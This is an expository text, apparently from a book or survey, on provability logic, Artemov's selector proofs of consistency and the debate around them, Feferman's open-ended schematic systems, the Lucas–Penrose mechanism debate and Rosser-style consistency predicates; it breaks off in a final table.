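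T can still prove that it proves every instance of explicit reflection. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) cites a 1962 result of Feferman's that even a weak system of arithmetic can prove this about T. So T proves "for every x, it is provable that if x is a proof of A, then A", but it cannot in general prove the same statement without the words "it is provable that".

Explicit reflection is of little use to a reasoner that already has a proof of A, since A is the last line of the proof. It is more useful when the reasoner has only a program that will output the proof. T can simulate the program, so it can infer A from "the output of this program is a proof of A" without assuming anything about its own reliability.

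### The Logic of Proofs

In 1933 Gödel had proposed reading the □ of an existing modal logic, S4, as "it is provable that". He wanted to explain intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, in which a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it. S4 adds three axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □A → A
- □A → □□A

It also has a rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A.

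□ cannot be the provability operator of T if it satisfies these principles, though they all sound right for informal provability. When A is 0=1, the second axiom becomes □(0=1) → 0=1, which is equivalent to ¬□(0=1). The rule then gives □¬□(0=1), which would mean that T proves Con(T).

The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, keeps "there is a proof in T" as the meaning of □ but replaces the axiom □A → A with Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the modal formulas that PA proves whichever arithmetical sentences replace their letters. GL cannot be combined with S4, because S4 proves □(□A → A) for every A, and Löb's axiom would then give □A, and so A, for every A.

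Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which he developed in the 1990s, keeps the principles of S4 but replaces each □ with a term for a particular proof. The terms start from variables, which stand for unspecified proofs, and constants, which stand for proofs of axioms. Three operations build further terms:

- **Application.** If s is a proof of A → B and t is a proof of A, then s·t is a proof of B. One joins the two proofs and adds the step that infers B.
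- **Checking.** If t is a proof of A, then !t is a proof of t:A. It is the calculation that verifies t.
- **Sum.** The term s+t is a proof of everything that s proves and everything that t proves. One writes one proof after the other. This requires a looser notion of proof, on which a derivation proves each of its lines and not only the last.

The logic also has t:A → A as an axiom, which is explicit reflection.

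For example, S4 proves (□A ∨ □B) → □(A ∨ B). To make the proofs explicit, let a be a proof of A → (A ∨ B) and b a proof of B → (A ∨ B). If x is a proof of A, then a·x is a proof of A ∨ B. If y is a proof of B, then b·y is. Without knowing which of these holds, one can still write

(x:A ∨ y:B) → (a·x + b·y):(A ∨ B).

Artemov proved that replacing the boxes in any theorem of S4 with suitable proof terms gives a theorem of the Logic of Proofs, and that replacing the terms in any theorem of the Logic of Proofs with boxes gives a theorem of S4. The formula □¬□(0=1), which caused the trouble above, becomes c:¬(x:(0=1)) for a suitable term c. This means that c proves that x, a single proof, is not a proof of 0=1. It does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, which concerns all proofs at once.

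| Principle | GL | S4 | Logic of Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is provable is true | not a theorem | □A → A | t:A → A |
| What is provable is provably provable | □A → □□A | □A → □□A | t:A → !t:(t:A) |
| Löb's axiom | □(□A → A) → □A | not a theorem | no counterpart |
| Meaning in arithmetic | some proof in T exists | comes from the proof terms | t is a proof in T |

The drawback is that the Logic of Proofs has no quantifiers over proofs. It can express "t is not a proof of 0=1" for any one term t, but it cannot express "no proof is a proof of 0=1", so it does not help settle whether the reasoner is consistent.

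### Selector proofs

S4 with quantifiers over numbers can express □∀x□F(x), which means it is provable that, for every x, F(x) is provable. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes both boxes explicit. A single proof v replaces the outer box, and a program s(x) replaces the inner one because the inner proof depends on x. The result is v:∀x[s(x):F(x)].

A *selector proof* in T of a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … consists of these two parts:

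- the **selector** s, a program that takes a number n and outputs a proof in T of F(n);
- the **verifier** v, one ordinary proof in T that the selector succeeds for every n.

Artemov requires the selector to be *primitive recursive*. Roughly, this means that the program computing it sets the number of times each loop will repeat before starting the loop, so the program always stops.

Artemov's best argument for accepting such proofs is that mathematicians already use them. PA has no single sentence expressing the principle of complete induction for all formulas. Textbooks prove the principle by showing how to derive it for any given formula ψ from ordinary induction applied to a related formula. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that anyone who refuses to count this as a proof in arithmetic has to say that arithmetic cannot prove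 complete induction.

Selector proofs add no new theorems to T. Suppose T proves ∀x[s(x):F(x)]. Then for each n it proves s(n):F(n), and explicit reflection gives F(n). If T proved only ∀x□F(x), deriving F(n) this way would require □F(n) → F(n), which T may be unable to prove.

A theory can nevertheless have a selector proof of a series whose general statement it cannot prove. One of Gadsby's examples uses Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, and so on. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and later steps follow the same pattern. Most of these sequences grow enormously before they shrink, but all of them eventually reach zero. PA proves this for each particular starting number but does not prove the general statement. It does have a selector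 proof of the series, because the proof for a given starting number needs only a limited amount of induction, and a program can work out how much.

### Artemov's selector for the consistency of arithmetic

In the 1920s David Hilbert called for a finitary proof that formal mathematics is consistent, meaning one that uses only concrete reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Most logicians think Gödel's second theorem ended this programme, because finitary methods appear to be weaker than PA, and even PA does not prove Con(PA). Artemov answers that Hilbert asked for an operation that deals with any given derivation and a proof that the operation always succeeds, not for a proof of Con(PA). On this reading, the consistency of PA is the series of statements "0 is not a proof of 0=1", "1 is not a proof of 0=1", and so on, and the right kind of proof for it is a selector proof.

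If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence in the series by calculation. The hard part is finding a selector that reflects a reason for consistency. The obvious reason is that PA's axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0=1 is false. PA cannot express this argument because, by Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

It can define truth up to any fixed level of complexity. For each k there is a formula Tr_k that works as a truth definition for formulas with at most k alternations between "for every" and "there is". For each such sentence A, PA proves that Tr_k holds of A's code if and only if A. Any one derivation D is finite, so its formulas have a maximum complexity, and the selector can choose a truth definition to suit it:

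1. Read through D and compute a k large enough for every formula in it.
2. Write out the formula Tr_k.
3. Write a proof in PA that every axiom used in D satisfies Tr_k.
4. Write a proof in PA that the rules of inference preserve Tr_k. It follows, by induction on the length of D, that every line of D satisfies Tr_k.
5. Write a proof in PA that 0=1 does not satisfy Tr_k.
6. Conclude that 0=1 is not a line of D.

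The verifier is a single proof in PA that these steps always produce a correct proof, so PA proves ∀x[s(x):¬(x:(0=1))].

Artemov's *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), which gave a first version of the argument, set off a long exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. In a post to the list, *Provability of Consistency* (2019), Richard Kimberly Heck objected that PA cannot carry out the proof, because it would need a truth definition Tr_k with k as a variable, and no such formula exists. But the verifier only needs to refer to the codes of the formulas Tr_0, Tr_1, Tr_2 and so on, which a program can compute. Heck soon accepted the theorem. Since then, the dispute has been over whether the theorem should be described as "PA proves its own consistency".

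### The same proof for inconsistent theories

A much shorter selector checks whether a given x is a proof of 0=1 in PA. If it is not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If it is, the selector adds a few lines to x deriving "x is not a proof of 0=1", since everything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this selector always outputs a correct proof.

This selector works just as well for inconsistent theories. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, made the point with a slightly different statement, "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0=1". The weak system IΣ₁ proves this about every theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, including PA with 0=1 added as an axiom. Heck concluded that this notion of consistency is too weak to be interesting, and compared it to the consistency statement built from Rosser's predicate.

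Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, since he had used that statement only as a contrast to his real proposal. Heck answered that the real proposal is an informal proof of the same thing and is straightforward to formalise. Artemov's later definition names the selector, whereas Heck's statement is only that proofs exist. This change does not meet the objection, as the short selector shows.

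He rejects the short selector in his 2024 and 2026 papers. He grants that it fits the definition of a selector proof, but argues that it gives no reason to think PA is consistent, because if x did prove 0=1, the program would output a sham proof that x did not. In his view, a consistency proof consists of an informal argument, with content, that no derivation ends in 0=1, and a formalisation of that argument in PA to check that it used nothing beyond PA's resources. Unlike the selector built on truth definitions, the short selector has no such argument behind it. He adds that defenders of the traditional view also rely on informal judgement when they dismiss Rosser's consistency statement as contrived.

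The comparison with Rosser is fair up to a point, but the traditional view also has a formal test, the three conditions D1–D3. Rosser's predicate must fail at least one of them, since otherwise the second theorem would apply to it. Nobody has given a comparable test that separates good selectors from bad ones, and logicians working on the subject have not consistently distinguished the two either. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, uses the short selector to prove that every theory extending a weak system called elementary arithmetic has a selector proof of its own consistency. Artemov's 2026 survey calls the short selector pathological but, a few pages later, lists this theorem as an extension of his framework.

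The selector built on truth definitions also fails to distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones. Artemov's 2024 paper extends it to any theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and the construction does not require T to be consistent. Let T be PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom. If D uses that axiom, the selector has to prove in T that 0=1 satisfies Tr_k, and it can, because T proves 0=1. It then proves in T that 0=1 does not satisfy Tr_k, and that D does not contain 0=1. PA can verify that all of these are correct proofs in T. PA differs from this T because PA's axioms are true, and a person has to judge that from outside the formal proof. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts T.

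### Relative consistency

Gadsby presents a result, which he credits to a 1994 paper by Aleksandar Ignjatović, that shows exactly how much a selector proof of consistency establishes. He does not take sides on what counts as proving consistency.

**Theorem.** T has a selector proof of the consistency of W if and only if T proves Con(T) → Con(W).

The reasoning is short, and T can carry it out:

- Suppose that if T is consistent, so is W. Take any x. If x is not a proof of 0=1 in W, T can show this by calculation. If x is such a proof, W is inconsistent, so T is inconsistent too and proves everything, including "x is not a proof of 0=1 in W". So T proves that sentence in both cases, and a program can search for the proof.
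- Conversely, suppose that for every x, T proves "x is not a proof of 0=1 in W". If some x were such a proof, T could show that by calculation as well, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, there is no such x, and W is consistent.

When W is T itself, the condition is that T proves Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves because it is a tautology. Gadsby notes that the selectors his theorem supplies need not have an informal argument behind them of the kind Artemov wants. Even so, the fact that T has a selector proof of its own consistency is not, by itself, evidence that T is consistent.

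The theorem also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of the stronger theory W = PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out to Artemov in February 2019. If PA had such a proof, it would prove Con(PA) → Con(W). Since W has Con(PA) as an axiom, W would then prove Con(W), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids if W is consistent. Using selectors to prove things about other selectors does not remove the limit, since Gadsby shows that a second layer of them proves nothing new.

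Artemov cites this limit to show that his method does not make every true general claim provable. The mathematician Timothy Chow had raised that worry on the mailing list, using Goldbach's conjecture as an example. The conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and each instance can be checked by a simple calculation. If proving a series required only a proof of each instance, anyone who proved the conjecture by any method would have shown that it has a finitary proof. In *Provability of Consistency*, a post in the same thread, Artemov (2019) called this argument a good joke and said he had not yet formulated a general principle covering such cases.

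By Gadsby's theorem, for any mechanically checkable property F, PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), … exactly when ∀xF(x) follows from PA together with Con(PA). Because a selector proof requires a verifier, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by some other method would not guarantee that PA has a selector proof of its instances. Someone who accepts a selector proof as establishing the general statement has, in effect, assumed that PA is consistent.

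### Is consistency a sentence or a series?

Artemov's defence is that consistency is not a general sentence of arithmetic. PA has non-standard models, structures that satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the quantifier in Con(PA) covers these elements too. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is a model in which some element c satisfies "c is a proof of 0=1". PA refutes this claim for every ordinary number, so c is not an ordinary number and does not code an actual derivation. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that the unprovability of Con(PA) leaves open whether PA can prove that its actual derivations are free of contradiction.

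Con(PA) is stronger than the series in one sense. If PA is consistent, adding the whole series to PA changes nothing, because PA already proves every member, while adding Con(PA) yields new theorems. But the same is true of any true general statement that has checkable instances and that PA does not prove, so this difference gives no special reason to treat consistency as a series. Complete induction is different, because no single sentence in the language of PA expresses it.

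The 2025 paper also proves, inside PA, that consistency and the series are equivalent. To state this in PA, Artemov uses a truth definition for simple sentences to express "every sentence in the series is true" as one sentence. PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). Since PA cannot prove Con(PA), it cannot prove this sentence either.

Chow thought that talk of non-standard numbers missed the point. In *Forward* (Chow 2019), another post to the list, he argued that the traditional view rests on the claim that anyone with a finitary proof of PA's consistency could turn it into a formal proof of Con(PA) in PA. He suggested that Artemov is really denying this claim by counting a schema as a proof when each of its instances is finitary. Chow found that position tenable but not new, and thought it had never become popular because people hesitate to call something with infinitely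 many instances a finitary object. A selector and its verifier together make a finite text that a machine can check, which partly addresses this concern.

The verifier proves less than Artemov wants to conclude. It proves that for every n, s(n) is a proof in PA that n is not a proof of 0=1. To conclude that no n is a proof of 0=1, one has to move from "PA proves that n is not a proof of 0=1" to "n is not a proof of 0=1" for every n at once. Explicit reflection allows this step for each n separately, but if PA could take it for all n together, it would prove Con(PA). Artemov can reply that a series needs no such final step, because there is nothing to prove beyond the instances. That position is coherent, but "PA proves its own consistency" then uses "proves" in a wider sense than the one in Gödel's theorem, so it does not contradict the theorem.

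Opinion on Artemov's work is divided. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, writes that it establishes the consistency of PA by finitary means and partly vindicates Hilbert's programme. Grobner takes the theorem to separate two kinds of uniformity. In the first, a single program produces a proof of every instance, and T verifies the program. In the second, T proves a single sentence covering all the instances. Gödel's theorem shows that a theory can have the first without the second. Grobner also traces the mathematical core to a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák on sentences of the form "no proof of a contradiction has length at most m". For PA and standard set theory, Pudlák found proofs of these sentences whose length grows only polynomially with m. This result is more informative than the existence of a selector because it bounds the size of the proofs.

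### Compact and non-compact proofs

The logician Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 which consistency proofs Gödel's second theorem rules out. In his answer, Artemov distinguished two kinds of selector proof. A selector proof in PA is *compact* if PA can prove that all the selector's outputs use axioms from one finite part of PA, and non-compact otherwise.

Gadsby showed that a series F(0), F(1), … has a compact selector proof in PA exactly when PA proves ∀xF(x). A proof of ∀xF(x) uses finitely many axioms, and every instance follows from those. Conversely, PA proves, for each finite part of itself, that everything provable in that part is true, so if PA proves that some finite part proves every F(x), it also proves ∀xF(x). Since PA does not prove Con(PA), it has no compact selector proof of the consistency series. The selector built on truth definitions is non-compact, because the truth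 definitions for more complex formulas need more and more instances of induction.

This answers Beklemishev's question precisely, but the short selector is also non-compact, for a different reason. If PA is consistent, no x is a proof of 0=1, so the program always writes out a simple calculation, and a small finite part of PA is enough for all of these calculations. The proof still counts as non-compact because PA cannot prove that the other case never arises. Non-compactness therefore doesn't show that a selector uses the full strength of PA's axioms, and it can't be the missing test for a good selector.

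### Artemov on Lucas, Penrose and self-verifying machines

In his 2026 survey, Artemov concludes that the result undermines the argument of Lucas and Penrose, which he takes to rest on the claim that a consistent machine cannot recognise its own consistency. The machine cannot prove Con(T), but Con(T) is a stronger condition than consistency, and the machine can verify in the selector sense that its actual derivations are free of contradiction. He also thinks that no logical barrier now prevents theorem provers and AI systems from verifying themselves, so that making AI safe and reliable becomes a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification.

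The first conclusion does not follow, because selector proofs leave the theorem set unchanged. Con(T) is still a true sentence that a consistent machine cannot prove, whether or not it is the best translation of "T is consistent". Lucas's argument fails for the reason Putnam gave, which does not depend on selector proofs.

Artemov stresses that the selector and its verifier form a finite certificate for self-verification, which an independent program can check. But such a certificate for PA with 0=1 added would also pass the check, so the certificate alone does not show that a machine is consistent. Artemov calls the informal half of his proof indispensable. A certificate is more useful when it concerns a different theory. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to show that if PA is consistent, so is a theory that adds to PA a weakened reflection principle, which PA does not prove.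 That proof gives an engineer who already trusts PA a reason to trust the stronger theory.

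## The view that a mind is a process of finding proofs

An explicit proof does not include the search that led to it. Artemov's selector and verifier, for example, make up a short text with no record of how he found them or what he tried first. Explaining how a reasoner gets from a question to a proof therefore requires a model of the search itself.

Feferman thought that mechanists should have been interested in the process of finding proofs all along. In papers of 2006, 2009 and 2011, he charged the debate with equivocation because it confuses how a mind works with what it can prove. He suggests that a mechanist really wants to explain the mechanisms that govern how humans produce proofs. Saying that some machine would list the same theorems does not explain those mechanisms.

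In his 1961 paper, Lucas argues about which sentences a machine can produce as true, but concludes that minds "cannot be explained as machines". Koellner avoids this mismatch between argument and conclusion by giving "the mind cannot be mechanized" one specific sense, which concerns only what an idealised mind and a Turing machine can output.

Feferman's comparison with linguistics is apt here, because two quite different grammars can generate the same set of correct sentences.

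### A choice at every step

Feferman proposes that an idealised version of mechanism, if logicians want one at all, should describe a mind constrained by axioms and rules. The rules usually permit many next lines in a proof, and the mathematician picks one. Feferman compares such a mind to the program of a *non-deterministic* Turing machine, whose instructions may allow several actions in a situation where an ordinary machine's instructions would fix one. Each run takes one of the allowed actions at every point, and the machine's theorems are the sentences that at least one run would reach.

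The toy language of even numbers has this structure. After the lines "0 is even" and "2 is even", the rules allow either "4 is even" or "0 is even" again. Direct keeps adding two until it reaches its target, while Detour overshoots and comes back. Both make legal choices within the same non-deterministic program. Removing the rule that subtracts two would make Detour's proofs illegal, which changes Feferman's model but leaves the set of theorems the same.

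His model still leaves out most of what one would want to know about a mathematician. It specifies the steps she may take but not which of them she will choose, and much of her skill is in making that choice.

A deterministic machine can list the same theorems by systematically trying every possible sequence of choices. Feferman notes that Lucas recognised this in 1961. The equivalence covers only the theorems, since no mathematician works by trying every legal sequence of steps.

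Feferman thinks that Gödel's theorems can disprove neither this version of mechanism nor the original, because the mechanist's empirical defence works for both. But he doesn't find this version believable as it stands. He finds it hard to imagine that any familiar formal system, from PA up to the standard axioms of set theory, underlies mathematical thought as people experience it. His main reason is that each of these systems has a fixed language.

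### Induction without a fixed language

According to the principle of induction, if 0 has a property P, and n+1 has P whenever n does, then every natural number has P. A mathematician who accepts this principle accepts it for any property that makes sense to her. In PA, induction covers only properties that can be expressed in its language, which has a fixed set of symbols for equality, zero, successor, addition and multiplication. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula of that language. Feferman thinks this collection of axioms makes sense to logicians studying the system from outside, but not as mathematics.

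In what Feferman calls an *open-ended schematic system*, P is a variable in a single, finitely stated schema, and the vocabulary may grow. Accepting the schema means accepting every meaningful instance one may meet, including instances in terms not yet invented. People already treat "P and Q implies P" this way. Feferman extends the idea to induction and to the set-theoretic principle that the members of a given set that have a property P form a set.

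The difference affects which theorems a reasoner can reach. Suppose a mathematician who accepts PA starts to use a new predicate, True, for the true sentences of PA's language. No formula of PA defines this predicate. She adopts the obvious principles: an equation is true if its two sides have the same value, "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, "for every x, A(x)" is true if all its numerical instances are, and so on. She can then give the argument for PA's consistency that PA could not express, and it matters where she uses induction.

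1. Every axiom of PA is true. To show this for the induction axiom about a formula A, she uses induction on the property "A(n) is true".
2. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in PA is true.
4. The sentence 0=1 is not true, so no proof in PA ends in it. This is Con(PA).

Lines 1 and 3 apply induction to properties that involve the new predicate, True. If induction covers only formulas without True, adding True and its principles yields no new theorems of arithmetic. If the schema is open-ended, she can apply the same form of induction to formulas containing True, and can then prove Con(PA), which PA cannot prove.

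### Feferman's second thesis

Feferman revised the thesis that all actual and potential mathematical theorems are the theorems of some formal system. His Second Formalist-Mechanist Thesis is that some open-ended schematic formal system completely constrains human mathematical thought. He points out that the two theses would be equivalent if one fixed language could express every mathematical concept.

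Feferman gives several reasons to think that no single language is adequate for mathematics. Set theory can express nearly all the concepts that mathematicians now use, but it can directly treat only "small" categories, where a category is a collection of structures together with the maps between them. It replaces some informal notions, such as knots and random variables, with substitutes that share their main properties. The vocabulary of mathematics has grown since the Greeks, and Feferman calls it hubris to suppose that it will ever stop growing. His best argument uses Tarski's theorem that truth for a language L is not definable in L. Adding a truth predicate for L produces a larger language that lacks its own truth predicate, and so on without end. A set theorist can dispute the example of knots, but the argument from truth applies to any language whose sentences have definite meanings.

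At any moment the reasoner has a definite vocabulary and definite principles, so some formal system T represents her at that moment. T does not prove Con(T), but she may prove it later by adding a truth predicate. This is compatible with the second thesis, which does not specify a final system. Feferman offers that thesis as an admittedly speculative way of straddling Gödel's disjunction.

Feferman's proposal works only if no program can predict the new concepts. If a program could list, in order, every concept the reasoner will ever add, together with its principles, another program could list the theorems of every stage. That second program would be a formal system by Gödel's 1965 definition, so the first thesis would be true of the reasoner. Feferman does not prove that the concepts are unpredictable. In his 2011 essay, which is partly about free will, he suggests that a mathematician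 may have real choices about which concepts to use, while fixed principles constrain her reasoning with them.

The second thesis also allows new principles to be added with each new concept, and these principles may be bad. Feferman's example is the concept "feasibly computable number". The number 1 is feasible, and adding 1 to a feasible number seems to give another feasible number. It then follows by open-ended induction that all numbers are feasible, including numbers too large for any computer to write out. Feferman concedes that his systems are not immune to such concepts.

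A related difficulty is that the thesis may rule out very little. If any principle may accompany a new concept, someone could introduce almost any axiom as a principle about some new notion. In their work on the "unfolding" of schematic systems, Feferman and Thomas Strahm ask which concepts and principles a person ought to accept once she has accepted a given system. A precise answer would give the thesis more content. But if a program could apply the answer, the results would again form a single formal system. The thesis has to leave the choice of concepts free enough that no program can enumerate them and still restrict it enough to be informative, and nobody has shown how to do both.

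### The study of informal proofs

The logician Wilfried Sieg took up Feferman's request for a theoretical account of the mathematical mind that "squares with experience". In *A Brief Note on Gödel, Nagel, Minds, and Machines* (2017), he argues that proof theory should expand and apply its formal tools to the informal proofs of mathematical practice. He sees *natural formalisation* as an important step towards this.

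An ordinary formalisation only has to end with the right theorem. When a logician translates a textbook proof into the language of set theory, pages of coding may hide the idea that made the proof work. A natural formalisation keeps the concepts and structure of the original argument, so that one can see which ideas the proof depends on and where a reader would need them.

Sieg connects this with automated theorem proving, where researchers have contrasted human-oriented and machine-oriented methods since the 1970s. The mathematician Timothy Gowers and his collaborators have pursued what Sieg calls a radically human-oriented approach. Sieg himself is interested in programs that use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for conceptually structured proofs. Unlike Feferman's non-deterministic model, such a program has a definite way of choosing the next step. If it finds the proofs that mathematicians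 find, this is evidence that its heuristics are good enough for those theorems. To show that people use the same heuristics, one would also have to compare the program's false starts and intermediate steps with theirs.

The project doesn't require all mathematical thought to be mechanical. Sieg reports in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Turing admitted that going beyond any particular formal theory needs non-mechanical steps of intuition. A researcher can study how people find proofs within a theory without knowing whether Turing was right.

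### What the theorem-set model idealises

K, the set of everything humans can prove, is a long way from any record of what they have proved. At every moment, as Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, observes, the collection of a person's actual proofs is finite. Any finite list of theorems is easy to mechanise, because a program can have the list built into it. The claim that some machine matches mathematicians' actual output is therefore true and uninteresting. The debate needs an infinite set, and Feferman, drawing partly on Shapiro, examines the idealisations that supply one:

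- The reasoner has unlimited time. A single mathematician dies after finitely many theorems, and pooling everyone's work only postpones the problem, since the human race will probably die out too. Horsten notes that Lucas idealises an individual mathematician and Penrose the mathematical community.
- The reasoner makes no lasting errors. Penrose argues that mathematicians trace and correct their mistakes when they detect them, so an idealised one would be consistent. Feferman asks whether even that mathematician could know with mathematical certainty that he is consistent.
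- One formal language expresses everything the reasoner means. For the Gödelian arguments the language of arithmetic is enough, but the open-ended view rejects a fixed language for mathematics as a whole.
- The reasoner can understand sentences of any length. This matters even for the supposedly simple sentence about an equation in Gödel's disjunction. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?*, warns that the equation's coefficients would be so huge that nobody could hope to write it down.

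Turing machines are also idealised, since they have unlimited time and tape. This suited Turing's purpose of proving negative results, because if no Turing machine can do a task, no real computer can either. But it makes the anti-mechanist's claim harder to establish, because a mind could surpass every computer that anyone could build without surpassing every Turing machine.

Shapiro compares the idealisations of unlimited lifespan and freedom from error to the distinction linguists draw between a speaker's *competence*, her underlying command of the language, and her *performance*, what she actually utters, with its slips and its limits of memory and breath. The comparison makes the idealisations seem respectable, since linguists often rely on similar ones, but it doesn't favour the theorem set. Kashtan (2020) explains in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that Noam Chomsky accounts for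 competence by postulating an abstract computational system within the mind. Such a system is closer to Feferman's axioms and rules than to a list of the theorems they produce.

The comparison is also weaker for errors than for lifespan. If competent speakers of English all judge on reflection that a sentence is grammatical, they can hardly be wrong. But Frege reflected carefully on his axioms, and they were still inconsistent.

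Shapiro concluded that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine it. Kashtan replies that this is little comfort to mechanists, who should want their view to withstand the argument because it is right rather than vague. Kashtan also points out that scientists cannot avoid idealising. They extrapolate from their observations and remove what they take to be interference to arrive at the phenomenon they try to explain. They can disagree about which idealisations to make, so an argument about K needs some defence of the ones that produced K.

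### Why a refutation would still reach the process

Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, gives the best reason for arguing about theorem sets anyway. He separates the *process form* of mechanism, the thesis that a computer could imitate how the mind operates, from the weaker *output form*, that it could imitate the mind's results.

The process form implies the output form. If a program reproduces every step by which the mind finds proofs, one can list exactly what the mind proves by running the program and writing down each theorem as it appears. The argument doesn't depend on how the program works. Feferman remarks that the Gödelian arguments target only the picture of the mind as a digital computer, not the rival theory that models it as a network of simple connected units. But if a digital computer can simulate the network, it can also list the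 network's theorems.

The implication does not hold in reverse. Someone could list the theorems of the toy language by tossing coins to pick each next even number, with each even number having its own small, nonzero chance of being picked that stays the same on every turn. With probability one, every theorem eventually appears, so the output is the same set that Direct prints. Also with probability one, no program reproduces the order of the list.

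If Lucas had shown that no machine can list what the mind proves, he could have concluded that no machine works as the mind does. Feferman's charge of equivocation is fair as a complaint about what mechanists should be trying to explain, but it doesn't answer Lucas's argument. Putnam's objection does, because it shows that Lucas has not ruled out a machine that lists what the mind proves.

One of the two limits on Krajewski's implication is that both forms must concern the same idealised reasoner. A program that reproduced everything an actual brain does would yield only a finite list of theorems, because the brain dies. To get from that list to K, we would have to say what the brain would prove with endless time and memory. That question has an answer for a Turing machine, because its instructions apply to a tape of any length. We have nothing comparable for working out how a brain would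 behave after a million years of work. Someone could therefore hold that every actual brain is mechanical but deny that K is a definite set, and a proof that no machine lists K would not refute that position.

The other limit is that the process must be mechanical throughout. Feferman's second thesis is that fixed principles constrain the mind, but its choice of concepts may be free. If no program generates those concepts, K may not be the theorem set of any formal system, but the second thesis could still be true. A successful version of Lucas's argument would refute the first thesis but not the second.

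The output form is much less useful than the process form for describing a mind. Feferman argues that Gödel's theorems do not refute the output form, but he thinks mathematical practice provides practically no evidence for it. Feferman (2009) also mentions a massive amount of anecdotal evidence that mathematical research is creative and not mechanical. That evidence bears only on the process form, because a non-mechanical process can have the same output as a mechanical one. No one can observe an infinite set of theorems, and any finite set fits infinitely many formal systems. But an observer can record how long a proof took, which attempts failed and what the mathematician tried next.

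## Whether the theorem set fixes what a reasoner knows about itself

An observer who had the whole infinite list of a reasoner's theorems could look up any sentence of arithmetic on it. But to learn whether the reasoner has proved its own consistency, she would need to know which sentence expresses that consistency, which depends on what the reasoner counts as a proof. Two reasoners can prove exactly the same sentences but differ in what they count as a proof. Different sentences then express their consistency, and their shared list of theorems may contain one of these sentences but not the other.

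### Rosser's predicate

Suppose two reasoners, Plain and Careful, go through the numbers in order, looking for codes of proofs in PA. Plain accepts the last line of every proof it finds. When Careful finds a proof of A, it accepts A unless a smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. △A means that Careful accepts A at some point, that is, for some n, n:A holds and m:¬A holds for no m smaller than n. Rosser used this predicate in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first theorem.

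If PA is consistent, Careful never rejects a proof, because PA never proves both A and ¬A. Plain and Careful then have the same theorem set. PA does not prove Con(PA), the claim that Plain never accepts 0=1. But it does prove ¬△(0=1), the same claim about Careful:

1. PA proves ¬(0=1). Let k be the code of such a proof.
2. Careful rejects any proof of 0=1 whose code is larger than k, since k codes a proof of the negation.
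3. Only finitely many numbers are no larger than k, and PA can verify by calculation that none of them codes a proof of 0=1.
4. So Careful never accepts 0=1.

This gives little reason to trust PA, because the same argument works for an inconsistent theory whose first proof of ¬(0=1) comes before its first proof of 0=1.

△ satisfies D1, so it must fail D2 or D3. Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that whether D2, D3 or both fail depends on the underlying proof predicate, including the order of the proofs. Arai constructed one version of △ that keeps D2 and another that keeps D3, and Guaspari and Solovay found versions that keep neither.

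The failures arise because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, Careful might accept A → B and A, but find a proof of ¬B before any proof of B. It would then reject B, contrary to D2. D3 can fail similarly. When Careful accepts A, PA can verify this by calculation, but if PA were inconsistent, Careful might first find a proof that it does *not* accept A.

Kurahashi also describes a cruder predicate, due to Andrzej Mostowski, that counts every proof except those ending in 0=1. PA trivially proves that 0=1 has no proof that counts. D1 and D3 hold, but D2 fails, because if PA were inconsistent, it would have proofs that count for A and for A → 0=1, but none for 0=1.

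### Feferman's presentation of the axioms

In 1960 Feferman put a condition on the axioms instead of the proofs. He listed the axioms of PA in order of code number as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and admitted Aᵢ only if A₁, …, Aᵢ are consistent together. A proof counts if it uses only admitted axioms.

PA proves that this system is consistent. Suppose someone derived 0=1 from admitted axioms. The derivation would use only finitely many of them, so one of these, Aᵢ, would come last in the list. Since Aᵢ is admitted, A₁, …, Aᵢ are consistent, so 0=1 cannot be derived from them.

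If PA is consistent, this procedure admits every axiom, and the system has exactly PA's axioms and theorems. For each axiom, PA can prove that the procedure admits it, because PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. But PA cannot prove that the procedure admits all of them. If it could, it could also prove Con(PA), by the argument in the last paragraph.

D1 and D2 hold here, so D3 must fail. An ordinary proof predicate describes something a machine can check by a finite calculation. But establishing that Aᵢ is admitted requires knowing that no derivation from A₁, …, Aᵢ ends in a contradiction, and that is a claim about all numbers.

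| Notion of proof | Proofs in PA that count | D2 | D3 | PA proves that 0=1 has no such proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all | yes | yes | no |
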